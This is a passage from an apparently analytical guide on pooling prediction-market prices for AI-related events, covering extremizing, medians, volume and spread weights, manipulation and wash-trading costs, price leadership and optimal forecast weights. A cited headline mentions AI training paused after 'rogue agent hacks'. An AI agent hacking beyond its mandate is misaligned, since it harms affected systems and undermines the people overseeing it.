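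Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tested the idea on the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the election, a contract on George W. Bush winning cost 55 cents, and polls suggested that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. The researchers fitted several distributions of belief to these two figures, assuming that traders resembled the public. The average belief was close to 55% for every distribution and every attitude to risk they assumed.

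This answer is convincing for ordinary political contracts but weaker for many AI contracts, because Wolfers and Zitzewitz find the largest errors when prices are near 0 or 1 and traders' beliefs vary widely. Beliefs about AGI probably vary by much more than 10 points.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls Manski's argument a red herring because what matters is how well prices predict events, and Manski offers no better way to combine information. That is a fair defense of using a single venue's price, which an analyst can check against outcomes without knowing anyone's beliefs. But Manski's model still matters for the merged market because it gives a third answer, for example when two venues have equal money and everyone's belief is close to their own venue's price.

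| How traders bet | Merged price, venues at 30% and 80% | Merged price, venues at 1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget on any advantage (Manski) | 50% | 10% |
| Logarithmic utility | 55% | 5.5% |
| Exponential utility | 57% | 3.2% |

The 10% in the first row looks odd because it ignores the lower venue. If each venue's traders have $1 million, then at 10 cents, $200,000 spent on Yes balances $1.8 million spent on No, so a fifth of the money from the higher venue is enough to hold the price there. Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023), in *Condorcet Markets*, describe such a price as a quantile of traders' beliefs, so a 10-cent price is the 90th percentile, whereas with Kelly bettors the price is the average belief. An analyst therefore can't use the idea of a merged market to choose the formula for cheap contracts without knowing how traders choose their bets.

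### Why averages can be too cautious

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) uses a coin example to show why extremizing can help. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is two-headed. Each sees one flip of the coin land heads and correctly says 2/3. The right combined answer is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but if they saw separate flips it is 4/5, the result of multiplying their odds.

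When the forecasters see separate flips, their average can be too low or too high. If both see heads, the average is 67%, but the correct probability is 80%. If only one sees tails, that forecaster knows the coin is fair and says 0%, so the average is 33%, but the correct probability is 0%. Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but their average is too close to 50% unless both see tails.

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that averages of differing calibrated forecasts are themselves uncalibrated. Satopää and colleagues describe these averages as underconfident. Baron and colleagues explained the intuition in 2014. If every forecaster says 60% and each has different information, someone who knew all of it could be much more confident. For example, if five forecasters each start from a 50% prior and reach 60% on independent evidence, the combined probability is 88%.

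Satopää and colleagues model forecasters as each seeing part of a common pool of evidence. The less these parts overlap, the more the average needs extremizing. Satopää and colleagues cite work by Mellers and colleagues in which extremizing improved forecasts of international events made by individuals, each of whom might know something the others didn't.

### Why the case is weaker for venues

A venue's price already combines the views of many traders. Traders on different venues read the same news about AI and can see each other's prices, so two prices of 15% may reflect almost the same evidence.

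*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) shows that shared evidence can even reverse the argument. To illustrate one of its models, suppose two lenders each look at two past borrowers to predict whether the next one will default. They start with no view about the default rate. The first lender sees two defaults and says 75%. The second sees one default and one repayment and says 50%. The average is 62.5%.

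If the lenders looked at four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted, and the right answer is 66.7%. But if both lenders looked at the same borrower for one of the defaults, there were only three borrowers and two defaults, and the right answer is 60%. The average is now too extreme because it counts the shared default twice.

When Tammet and colleagues gave two sources one shared and one private piece of evidence each, the best extremizing factor was about 1.2, far below the 2 that is correct for independent evidence. Even that factor left an average loss of 0.044 bits, because the right adjustment depended on what each source had seen. A factor of 1.2 would move the logarithmic pool of 30% and 80% from 56.7% to 58.0%. Even mild extremizing has a large effect on low-priced contracts, and the same factor would cut the pool of 1% and 10% from 3.2% to 1.7%.

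The direction of the adjustment is also uncertain. The usual formula moves forecasts away from 50%, but Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that they should move away from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one. Suppose two venues both price an AI event at 15%. With a factor of 1.2, moving away from 50% gives 11%, while moving away from a base rate of 5% gives 18%.

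Of the two hypothetical venues used earlier to illustrate calibration, one prices every question at 10%, including those that the other correctly prices at 40%. Their average on those questions is 25%, which is too cautious, as Ranjan and Gneiting's result implies. Moving the average away from 50% would make it worse, because it would fall further below 40%. It would be better to give the uninformative venue little or no weight.

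The sensible default for venue prices on AI questions is therefore not to extremize. A small extremizing factor is defensible if there is a base rate to move away from and specific evidence that traders on each venue have different information, for example because one venue attracts researchers who don't trade on the other. If the prices differ only because of fees or locked-up money, the gap is no reason to extremize.

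### When the median is safer

The median is useful when there are at least three venues and one number may be wrong in a way the analyst can't check, for example because the price is stale or the contract contains an exception nobody noticed. Suppose three venues give 10%, 12% and 40%. The linear pool is 20.7%, the logarithmic pool is 17.8% and the median is 12%. If the 40% is an error, it hardly affects the median.

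An error in the other direction does more harm to the logarithmic pool. If the venues give 0.1%, 10% and 12%, the linear pool is 7.4%, the median is 10% and the logarithmic pool is only 2.4%. A single venue at exactly zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the other prices are. Pennock and Wellman note an equivalent effect in their market, where a trader who is certain that something is impossible effectively dictates the price. An analyst should therefore never enter a displayed "0%" as zero when the site has rounded it down.

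Locked-up money creates the same danger for long-dated contracts. At an interest rate of 4%, a 3-cent contract with a year to run is consistent with any belief from zero to 3.1%, as calculated earlier. Combining that range with a 10% forecast from Metaculus gives 5.0% to 6.6% with the linear pool and zero to 5.6% with the logarithmic pool. For such a contract, the linear pool is safer if there are only two venues, and the median is safer if there are more.

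The median discards useful information when all the numbers are sound. In the example that Neyman and Roughgarden use to introduce pooling, three equally trusted weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool is 35%, the logarithmic pool is 31% and the median is 25%. The median would still be 25% if the highest forecast rose to 99%, even if that rise reflected a real change in the storm's path. In an AI market, the outlying price may likewise be the first to reflect news, so it is worth checking the times of the latest trades before using the median.

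## Weighting venues by volume, liquidity and price leadership

The linear and logarithmic pools both need a weight for each venue. Some public aggregators give more weight to venues with more money in them. "More money" can refer to several quantities that often rank venues differently, and there is little evidence that ranking venues by any of them identifies the more accurate price.

### Four measures of a market's size

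Volume is the amount traded over a period, and open interest is the amount held in contracts that have not yet resolved. If one trader buys 100 newly created contracts and sells them to a second, who sells them to a third, the volume is 300 contracts but the open interest is 100. Volume can show how actively people are trading on news, while open interest shows how much they still have at stake. Open interest is the closest visible substitute for the wealth weights in a merged market, although it excludes money that traders are holding back.

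Depth is the size of the orders waiting near the current price, and indicates how hard it is to move the price. The spread indicates how precisely those orders determine the price and how much a trader loses by buying and immediately selling.

A contract can have high total volume even when its price is low or its spread is wide. In Polymarket's market on Anthropic's IPO valuation, the $1.75 to $2.00 trillion range had $127,216 of volume, nearly twice as much as the leading range, although its price was only 18%. The $2.00 to $2.25 trillion range had four times the volume of the range above $2.50 trillion, but its spread was 7.9 cents, compared with 0.1 cents. Even in log-odds, its spread was about three times as wide. Much of that volume may date from weeks when traders expected a higher valuation. Total volume never falls, so it stays high after most of a contract's traders have left.

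Recent volume can also mislead. In *Will Anthropic have the third best AI model at the end of April 2026?* (2026), Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket contracts, accurately describes a contract on the ranking of AI models as having heavy volume but thin liquidity. Traders had exchanged $7,800 in a day, but the orders waiting in the book totaled only $3,100.

Venues may also report volume in different units. A sale of 10,000 contracts at 10 cents each counts as 10,000 if a venue reports contracts and as $1,000 if it reports what buyers paid. An analyst should convert every venue's volume to contracts before comparing venues.

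### Bellwether's pooled price

The Bellwether project publishes combined prices, partly to give news outlets something more reliable to cite than one venue's latest quote. *How We Built a Trustworthy Price* describes how Bellwether calculates a volume-weighted average price. The project collects every trade on Polymarket and Kalshi over the past six hours, multiplies each trade's price by its number of contracts, and divides the sum by the total number of contracts.

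If there were fewer than 10 trades in six hours, Bellwether extends the window to 12 hours and then to 24. If nobody has traded for 24 hours, it shows the last available average and labels it stale.

In Bellwether's example, 40,000 contracts trade on Polymarket at about 58 cents and 5,000 on Kalshi at about 35 cents. The average is

(40,000 × 0.58 + 5,000 × 0.35) / 45,000 = 0.554,

or about 55%. This is a linear pool with weights of 8/9 and 1/9. A logarithmic pool with the same weights also gives 55.4%, while equal weights give 46.5%. The choice of weights therefore matters far more here than the choice of formula.

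Bellwether's text describes the weights as dollar amounts, but its formula uses the number of contracts. The formula is better because dollar weights depend on which side the venue labels Yes. The example gives 56.4% when weighted by dollars spent on Yes shares and 54.3% when weighted by dollars spent on No shares.

Pooling the trades also hides how many came from each venue. If every trade in the last six hours was on Polymarket, the combined price is just Polymarket's price, even if Kalshi has a current quote. If Kalshi's only trades came before an important model release and Polymarket's came after it, the average mixes old beliefs with new ones. For a thinly traded AI contract, taking a current midpoint from each venue and then weighting the midpoints is better.

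### The cost of pushing a price

Bellwether also publishes a warning about manipulation. For each venue, it simulates increasingly large orders against the order book until the price moves 5 cents, and records how much money this takes. The market's score is the lowest of these amounts, because someone who wants a misleading headline only has to move the price on the cheapest venue.

Suppose the best bid for an AI contract is 39 cents, and the offers to sell are 500 shares at 41 cents, 1,000 at 43, 2,000 at 44 and more at 46. Buying the first three lots costs $1,515 ($205 + $430 + $880) and raises the best offer from 41 to 46 cents.

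Bellwether's figure is the cash a manipulator needs, but the expected loss can be less than a tenth of it. If the event's true chance is 40%, the 3,500 shares are worth $1,400 on average, so the manipulator's expected loss is $115 plus fees.

A fixed 5-cent test is also too lenient for cheap contracts. Moving a price from 50% to 55% changes the log-odds by 0.20, while moving it from 5% to 10% changes them by 0.75 and doubles the apparent risk. For a contract at 5 cents, the cost of moving the price by 1 or 2 cents is more informative.

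### Manipulation and fake volume

Bellwether bases its choice of average on a theorem in *Robust Benchmark Design* by Duffie and Dworczak (2021). They studied financial benchmarks such as LIBOR, an interest rate that banks manipulated because the value of their other contracts depended on it. They proved that when participants have such a motive and can't be stopped from splitting their orders, the volume-weighted average price is the best benchmark among unbiased weighted averages.

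Weighting trades by volume prevents traders from gaining influence by splitting their orders. If every trade counted equally, someone could break an order for 1,000 contracts into 1,000 trades and get 1,000 times the influence.

The theorem supports volume weighting as a defence against manipulation, but gives no reason to expect a more accurate forecast. It is about estimating what traders would pay if nobody were distorting the price, so if honest traders overpay for unlikely outcomes, the average reproduces their mistake.

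Even that defence depends on how much honest trading there is. If others have traded V contracts and a manipulator trades v contracts at d cents above the average, the average rises by

d × v / (V + v).

A manipulator trading at 10 cents above Bellwether's 55% would have to trade 45,000 contracts, as many as everyone else combined, to raise it by 5 points. If only 1,000 contracts had changed hands in the window, another 1,000 would be enough.

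Wash trading makes this even cheaper. In a wash trade, the same person is on both sides, so volume rises but nobody takes on risk. The price must be between the best bid and the best ask, because otherwise someone else's order would fill first. That leaves little room on a contract with a 1-cent spread, but on the $2.00 to $2.25 trillion range of the Anthropic market, where the bid was 3.2 cents and the ask was 11.1 cents, a wash trader could have recorded trades at 4 cents or at 11.

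Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, searched Polymarket's public records for accounts that rarely kept a position and traded mainly with similar accounts. They estimated that wash trades made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over roughly three years, and close to 60% in December 2024. One likely motive was the hope that Polymarket would issue a crypto token and reward active accounts with it. Someone trading for that reason doesn't care about the price, but the trades still inflate Polymarket's weight when venues are weighted by volume.

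Wash trading distorts a volume-weighted average most when the venues appear to be about the same size. If a quarter of the Polymarket trades in Bellwether's example were fake, removing them would lower the average only from 55.4% to 54.7%. If each venue had instead reported 10,000 contracts traded and 60% of Polymarket's were fake, removing them would lower the average from 46.5% to 41.6%.

### The price for an Anthropic training pause

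On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted on X that Anthropic had a 40% chance of pausing AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) repeated the figure and told AI infrastructure investors that it was too high to ignore, because traders had real money at risk.

The important question is how much money was behind the price, but neither the text of the post nor the article gives the volume, spread or depth. If the order book was as thin as the one for the April contract on AI rankings, a few hundred dollars could have moved the price several points. A reader of the headline couldn't tell whether the 40% was a well-supported estimate or the result of one person's order.

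Later events don't settle the matter. Anthropic had halted some training before the price appeared, as Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In the passage of Amodei's essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the delay runs from November to January.

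A delay that began in November would be too late for an October contract. This suggests the answer was No, unless Anthropic also paused other training in October or the contract's rules counted a decision to pause. None of these reports includes Polymarket's ruling.

Even if the outcome were certain to be No, that would not show that the price was wrong, since events with a 40% chance fail to happen 60% of the time. An analyst would have had to judge the 10 October price by that day's order book.

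### Whether liquid markets are more accurate

Bellwether had planned to weight prices by liquidity, but first tested the idea on order books from roughly 3,000 resolved Polymarket and Kalshi markets. Markets with narrow spreads were not systematically more accurate than those with wide ones, and depth was even less informative. The result was the same across different markets, within markets over time, and within separate price ranges.

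Bellwether reports no error margins, and a sample of this size can rule out only large effects. Suppose 600 of the markets had prices near 70%, half with narrow spreads and half with wide ones. The two groups' Yes rates would typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone, so a real difference of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

Bellwether cites a similar result from Tetlock (2008) on TradeSports, an early betting exchange. Greater liquidity did not improve calibration there and may have made prices worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. The proposed explanation is that uninformed traders supply much of the liquidity by leaving orders in the book. Better-informed traders profit from those orders, but the extra uninformed trading also adds noise to the price, so the balance between information and noise hardly changes.

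*Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang's study of political markets in the 2024 campaign, reports that on the eve of the election, 93% of markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. This may seem to show that small venues are better, since Polymarket was far more liquid than PredictIt, where positions were limited to $850 according to Bellwether. Bellwether concludes that the diversity of traders matters more than the amount of capital.

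That conclusion doesn't follow, because the percentages cover all the active political markets on each venue, and the venues listed different questions. If 90% of the questions on a perfectly calibrated venue are safe races priced at 98% and the rest are close races priced at 55%, the favourite wins about 94% of the time. On another perfectly calibrated venue, with 40% safe races and 60% close ones at the same prices, the favourite wins only about 72% of the time, entirely because the mix of questions is different.

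Yang's results favour heavily traded contracts, because the overpricing of Yes, which Yang measures as λ, is close to zero above $10,000 of volume. All seven valuation ranges in Polymarket's Anthropic market were above that level, so on this evidence none needed the λ correction described earlier.

Yang's finding and Bellwether's can both be right, because λ measures average bias and Bellwether tested accuracy. Prices with no average bias can still be uninformative. High volume may therefore justify a smaller bias correction to a price without justifying more weight for that price in a pool.

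In Le's data, trades in Kalshi's political contracts took place at prices too close to 50%, and the bias was greater for large trades than for small ones. On Polymarket, the difference between large and small trades was small enough to be due to chance. A volume-weighted average gives more weight to large trades, so on Kalshi it could make the bias in political prices worse.

One AI-related contract shows how easily a single case can mislead. In June 2026, Orrery's *Will Anthropic IPO by October 31, 2026?* (2026) gave a Polymarket price of 43 cents, with no trading that day, $298 of liquidity and a 73-cent spread. By 19 August, according to Orrery, the price was 74 cents, with $25,800 of daily volume and $23,100 of liquidity. Anthropic's shares did not start trading until 19 November, so the June price was closer to the outcome. But if 43 cents was the midpoint, the June bid was about 6.5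 cents and the ask about 79.5. Those quotes were consistent with almost any probability, including the 74% that traders later settled on.

Choosing weights requires comparing the accuracy of liquid and illiquid venues on the same questions at the same time, and none of this evidence comes from such a comparison. Until someone makes one, volume is a poor basis for deciding which of two prices for an AI event is more accurate.

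### Which venue moves first

Weights could also be based on price leadership. If Kalshi's price usually follows Polymarket's, an analyst might give Polymarket more weight. Simple correlations can't establish which venue leads, because two prices that react to the same news are highly correlated whichever moves first.

Information shares are the standard tool for this in finance. The method assumes that all the venues track one common price and that departures from it are temporary. A statistical model, fitted to short-interval changes in each venue's log-odds, separates movements that die out from movements that the other venues eventually adopt. If unexpected movements on different venues are uncorrelated, the information share of venue j is

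IS_j = ψ_j²σ_j² / Σ_k ψ_k²σ_k²,

where σ_j is the typical size of an unexpected movement on venue j and ψ_j is its lasting effect on the common price, per unit of movement. Suppose movements on two venues are equally large, but 80% of a movement on one becomes permanent and only 20% on the other. The leader's share is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. When movements are correlated, the share depends on which venue the model credits with the overlap, so researchers report a range and often its midpoint.

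In *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) applied the method to five-minute prices for a Trump win in the 2024 US election from Polymarket, Kalshi, the British exchange Betfair and six bookmakers. The average gap between these nine venues was 6.2 points, about twice the gap that Gebele and Matthes found between Polymarket and Kalshi after costs.

The 6.2-point difference is so large partly because Aktuğ and Torul converted bookmakers' odds to probabilities without removing their profit margin. If a bookmaker pays $1.91 for each winning $1 bet on either side of an even race, its odds imply a 52.4% chance for each side. The difference therefore includes the bookmakers' margin as well as any disagreement about the election.

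In the main sample, Polymarket and Betfair together account for nearly 85% of the information share, and no bookmaker has more than 11%. That sample has only six venues and leaves out Kalshi, which launched its election market in October. The shares vary greatly with the sample and the time scale.

| Sample | Polymarket | Betfair | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six venues, January–November, every 5 minutes | 47.5% | 37.1% | not included |
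| Seven venues, same period, every 5 minutes | 42.9% | 28.2% | not included |
| Seven venues, same period, every hour | 11.9% | 43.2% | not included |
| Nine venues, 4 October–5 November, every 5 minutes | 43.8% | 5.7% | 40.9% |

Polymarket's prices lead at five minutes and Betfair's at one hour. Aktuğ and Torul attribute this to how the venues set prices, describing Polymarket as an automated market maker that reprices immediately but has little depth, and Betfair as a slower but deeper order book. But Polymarket also uses an order book, so this explanation is weak.

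Stale quotes are a more serious problem. When a venue posts no new price, the model carries the old one forward, so the eventual update looks like one large surprise. The squares of five 1-point moves add up to 5, while the square of a single 5-point jump is 25, so rare updates inflate a venue's share. Everygame, a bookmaker whose price changed in only 0.1% of the five-minute intervals, received a share of 21%, and 38% with hourly data. In the two weeks around the attempt to assassinate Trump, it updated twice and received 51%. Aktuğ and Torul call these figures artifacts and leave Everygame out of their main sample.

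The problem probably extends beyond Everygame. In Aktuğ and Torul's data, Polymarket's price changed in 1.1% of the five-minute intervals, or about three times a day. That is hard to believe for a contract with billions of dollars in trading, and suggests that the data missed many price changes. They also simulated venues with equal true shares and the update rates seen in the data, and Betfair's share came out 48 points too high. Betfair updated more often than any other venue in their table of update rates, so this result doesn't support their conclusion that the method favours stale venues. It suggests instead that Betfair's estimated share of 37% may be too high.

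The statistical uncertainty is also very large. In the seven-venue sample, the 90% interval for Polymarket's share runs from 1.8% to 84.4%. In the final month, the interval for Kalshi runs from 0.8% to 41.7%. Leadership also shifted during the year. From May to July, Betfair and the bookmaker William Hill each had 30 to 45%, and Polymarket had 5 to 10%. By autumn Polymarket had risen to 30 to 45%, so weights fitted in June would have been badly out of date by October.

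Ng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Price Discovery and Trading in Modern Prediction Markets*, also studied the 2024 election and found that Polymarket's prices led Kalshi's, especially when trading was heavy. This agrees with Aktuğ and Torul. They also found that the direction of large trades helped predict later price changes. That is compatible with Le's finding about large trades on Kalshi, because a trade can push the price in the right direction and still take place at a badly calibrated price.

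The same distinction limits what price leadership can contribute to a pool. A venue that always prices an event 4 points too high but reacts to news an hour before the others can have almost the whole information share, because its movements are informative even though its level is biased. Leadership is a reason to prefer one venue's quote in the hour after a model release, when the others may not have caught up, but it doesn't help with a gap that has lasted for weeks.

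Nobody could reliably estimate information shares for most AI contracts. Aktuğ and Torul used 16,460 observations of one of the most heavily traded contracts ever listed and still got intervals more than 80 points wide. A simpler, more practical measure from the same study is how often each venue moves first. Across 45 episodes in which prices jumped at several venues within half an hour of each other, Polymarket moved first in 49%, Betfair in 33% and the bookmaker BetOnline in 18%. An analyst could keep a similar record for major AI announcements.

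### Choosing the weights

For venues that have passed the earlier checks on terms and timing, equal weights are a better starting point than volume weights. A wide spread is still a good reason to reduce a venue's weight, because it makes the midpoint less precise. If traders' belief could lie anywhere between the bid and the ask with equal probability, the squared error of the midpoint averages h²/3, where h is half the spread. That suggests weights proportional to

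1 / (a² + h²/3),

where a is the typical size of the other errors that the venues do not share.

Nobody has measured *a* for AI contracts. If *a* is 5 points, a venue with a 5.6-cent spread gets 48% of the weight and a venue with a 2-cent spread gets 52%, so ordinary differences in spread hardly change the weights. If the first venue had the 73-cent spread of the June IPO contract, it would get only 5%.

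Market depth is more useful for spotting unreliable prices than for weighting venues. If a few hundred dollars could move a venue's price by 5 cents, the analyst should check the past day's prices for a sudden move that no news explains. If there is one, the price before the move is safer to use.

Volume weighting also has no obvious way to handle venues that don't use dollars, such as Manifold. Beeks.ai's *Methodology*, which describes another aggregator, gives Manifold equal weight in one passage and no weight in another. If Polymarket priced an event at 30% and Manifold at 50%, the combined probability would be 40% under the first rule and 30% under the second.

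Metaculus has no spread, but a median of a few forecasts is still imprecise. With n independent forecasters whose probabilities have a standard deviation of s, the error of the median is roughly 1.25 × s/√n, or about 5 points for 14 forecasters and a standard deviation of 15 points. Using 5² in place of h²/3 gives Metaculus about a third of the weight in a pool with an exchange whose spread is 2 cents. With 120 forecasters, its share rises to about 48%.

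## Weighting venues by track record and incentive type

The amount of money on a venue and the speed of its price changes are poor guides to its accuracy. An analyst can instead score each venue's past forecasts and give more weight to venues with better records. For AI questions, records that allow a fair comparison are hard to find.

### Scoring the same questions at the same time

Published averages can rank venues in the wrong order because they cover different mixes of topics. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), a report from the play-money venue Hypermind, cites average Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.165 for 259 Polymarket markets and 0.199 for 183 Kalshi markets. Recalculated for Hypermind's own mix, which is mostly elections and geopolitics, the scores are 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi.

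A venue's score also depends on when its prices are scored. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) scored market prices on 113 geopolitical questions. The average Brier score was 0.136 in the first half of a question's life and 0.093 in the second. These figures are half the published ones because the study uses a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. An analyst who scored one venue early and another late could find a gap of about 0.04 between two equally skilled venues.

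A fair comparison uses questions that both venues listed on equivalent terms, with both prices read at the same moment. The table shows the data needed, using invented questions and prices.

| Question | Read on | Venue A | Venue B | Outcome | A's score | B's score | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model from a lab by June | 1 March | 30% | 40% | Yes | 0.490 | 0.360 | −0.130 |
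| Company tops a leaderboard in May | 1 April | 15% | 25% | No | 0.023 | 0.063 | +0.040 |
| Lab pauses training by July | 1 May | 60% | 55% | No | 0.360 | 0.303 | −0.058 |

Venue B is better by 0.049 on average, mostly because of the first question. The analyst should also record spreads and note which questions depend on the same event. If the analyst reads prices every day, they should average the daily differences within each question, because thirty readings of one question have only one outcome.

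Taking differences question by question removes much of the luck, since a surprising outcome hurts both venues. If their prices differ by g and the event has a true chance π, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

2g√(π(1 − π)).

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a real-money and a play-money exchange on the same 208 American football games. Its standard error for the difference in accuracy is equivalent to 0.016 in Brier score, the value expected if the exchanges had priced two unrelated sets of games. The exchanges' prices on a game typically differed by about 4.4 points, so the paired formula gives a standard error of about 0.003.

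### How many questions it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage δ at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s/δ)²

matched questions, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If s is 0.05, detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes 196 questions. The test results in Dana and colleagues' study imply values of s between 0.03 and 0.06, for which the answer ranges from about 75 to 310.

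Even 200 questions may be too few. If venue A always gives the true probability and venue B misses it by g, A's expected advantage is only g². A 10-point miss produces an advantage of 0.01, which 200 questions are enough to detect if the events have a true chance of about 7%. For events near 50%, it takes about 780 questions, or more than 3,000 if the miss is 5 points.

Several related questions provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares daily Brier scores over the same days of the 2024 US presidential race. Kalshi and three other betting markets without tight limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt scored 0.219, and three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

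The markets scored better here, but on only one event. A forecaster who gave Trump 50% every day would have scored 0.25, and one who gave him 58% would have scored 0.176. The ranking mostly reflects how high a probability each source gave Trump, and it would have reversed if Harris had won.

Few matched datasets for AI-related venues come close to 200 questions. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared the two sites on 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold, and scored both over the same period. The design is good, although Manifold's traders could look up the Metaculus forecast before betting, and many of the questions were about the war in Ukraine. Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* describes a project that had matched 43 questions across Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold and was still checking the data for errors. With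 s at 0.05, 64 questions are enough to reliably detect an advantage of about 0.018, and 43 are enough to detect one of about 0.021.

### The weights that minimize error

Suppose an analyst does have a good record for two venues. Bates and Granger worked out the best weights in 1969, in a paper that began the literature reviewed by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*. If both venues are right on average, the weight on the first that minimizes the squared error is

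w₁ = (s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the typical sizes of the two venues' errors and r is the correlation between those errors. The second venue gets 1 − w₁. The table shows the results for errors of 10 and 12 points.

| Correlation | Weight on first venue | Error with these weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 7.7 points | 7.8 points |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
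| 0.8 | 0.92 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 9.9 | 10.7 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the second venue has a weight of −0.29. Its errors then tend to be larger versions of the first venue's, so moving away from its price cancels part of the first venue's error. If the first venue prices an event at 30% and the second at 40%, the combined probability is 27%, lower than either price. The second venue's weight is negative whenever the correlation r exceeds s₁/s₂, which is 0.83 here.

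Few analysts could defend a forecast of 27% to a client who can see both prices. The weighting that produces it also barely improves on the 10-point error from using the first venue alone. Small mistakes in r change the weights a lot, and raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the first venue's weight from 1.29 to 1.88.

For yes-or-no events, the weights are especially hard to estimate because an analyst sees only the outcome, never the true probability. The randomness of the outcome affects both venues' errors equally and cancels out of the formula, but it still adds noise to any estimate. The standard error of w₁ is roughly

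σ/(g√n),

where σ is the typical difference between outcome and price, g is the typical gap between the venues, and n is the number of independent questions.

The football study is a good check on this formula. With σ at 0.47, a gap of 4.4 points and 208 games, the formula gives a standard error of 0.74. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues regressed results on both prices and got weights of 0.50 for the real-money exchange and 0.51 for the play-money one, with standard errors of 0.75 and 0.72. The 95% interval for the first weight runs from about −1 to 2, so the regression is compatible with almost any weighting, although they took the equal weights as a sign of equal accuracy.

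### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters have found for decades that simple averages often do better than weights that should be optimal in theory. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues note that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series in the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 time series.

The usual explanation is that estimating the weights adds more error than the better weights remove. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes work showing that an estimated optimal weight is often further from the true optimum than equal weights are. In the two-venue example, the best weight at a correlation of 0.5 is 0.68, which is 0.18 away from an equal split. With 200 matched questions and σ at 0.4, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.25, so the estimate would typically miss the best weight by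 more than an equal split would.

There is also little to gain from unequal weights. In that example, equal weights raise the error only from 9.3 to 9.5 points. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests cannot distinguish estimated weights from equal ones when the underlying forecasts are the same. This is a reason to be sceptical when an aggregator claims that its weights beat a simple average on a few dozen questions.

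Most of this research studies forecasts of quantities such as economic growth. The argument about estimation error should be stronger for AI contracts, because a Yes or No outcome reveals less about a forecast's quality than a growth figure does, and there are fewer outcomes to learn from.

Equal weights are optimal if all venues have errors of the same size and every pair has equally correlated errors. The correlations are likely to differ when two exchanges share traders and a third venue does not. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that when the sources are equally accurate, the best fixed weights are those that maximize the expected disagreement among them. A venue that differs from the others should therefore get more weight than one that nearly repeats them.

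Suppose three venues are equally accurate, and the errors of two exchanges have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with those of Metaculus. The best weights are then 26% for each exchange and 47% for Metaculus. An analyst can get close to this without any estimation by averaging the two exchanges first and then averaging the result with Metaculus. The benefit is small, though. If each venue's error is 10 points, the combined error is 8.6 points with the best weights and 8.7 with equal weights.

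### How little a fourth venue adds

Correlation also limits what any set of weights can achieve. If n equally accurate venues have errors with correlation r, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent venues. Four venues with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 4/3.4, or about 1.2. If each has an error of 10 points, the average has an error of 9.2 points, compared with 5 points for four independent venues. Adding more venues of the same kind can never bring the equivalent number above 1/r, or 1.25.

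No one has measured r for AI contracts, but it is probably high because traders on different venues share much of their evidence. An analyst who finds four venues between 12% and 16% has therefore learned only slightly more than from the first venue alone, and the narrow range does not measure how uncertain the event is.

### Shrinking the weights and updating them

An analyst who has some record can shrink the estimated weights toward equality, as with the bias corrections earlier. For two venues, this gives

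w = 0.5 + λ(ŵ − 0.5), with λ = τ²/(τ² + SE²),

where ŵ is the estimated weight, SE is its standard error, and τ is how far the best weight typically lies from one-half. Suppose τ is 0.15 and the estimate is 0.68. With 200 matched questions, λ is about 0.26 and the weight is 55%. With 43 questions, the weight is 51%, which is hardly worth the effort of collecting the data.

Bates and Granger suggested a simpler method that ignores the correlation and weights each source by the inverse of its squared error. For errors of 10 and 12 points, this gives weights of 59% and 41%. The method never produces a negative weight, and Wang and colleagues report that in large tests it did better than methods that estimated the correlations.

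Weights can also change as questions resolve. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, study an algorithm for the logarithmic pool that starts from equal weights and adjusts them after each outcome. A simplified version for two venues is

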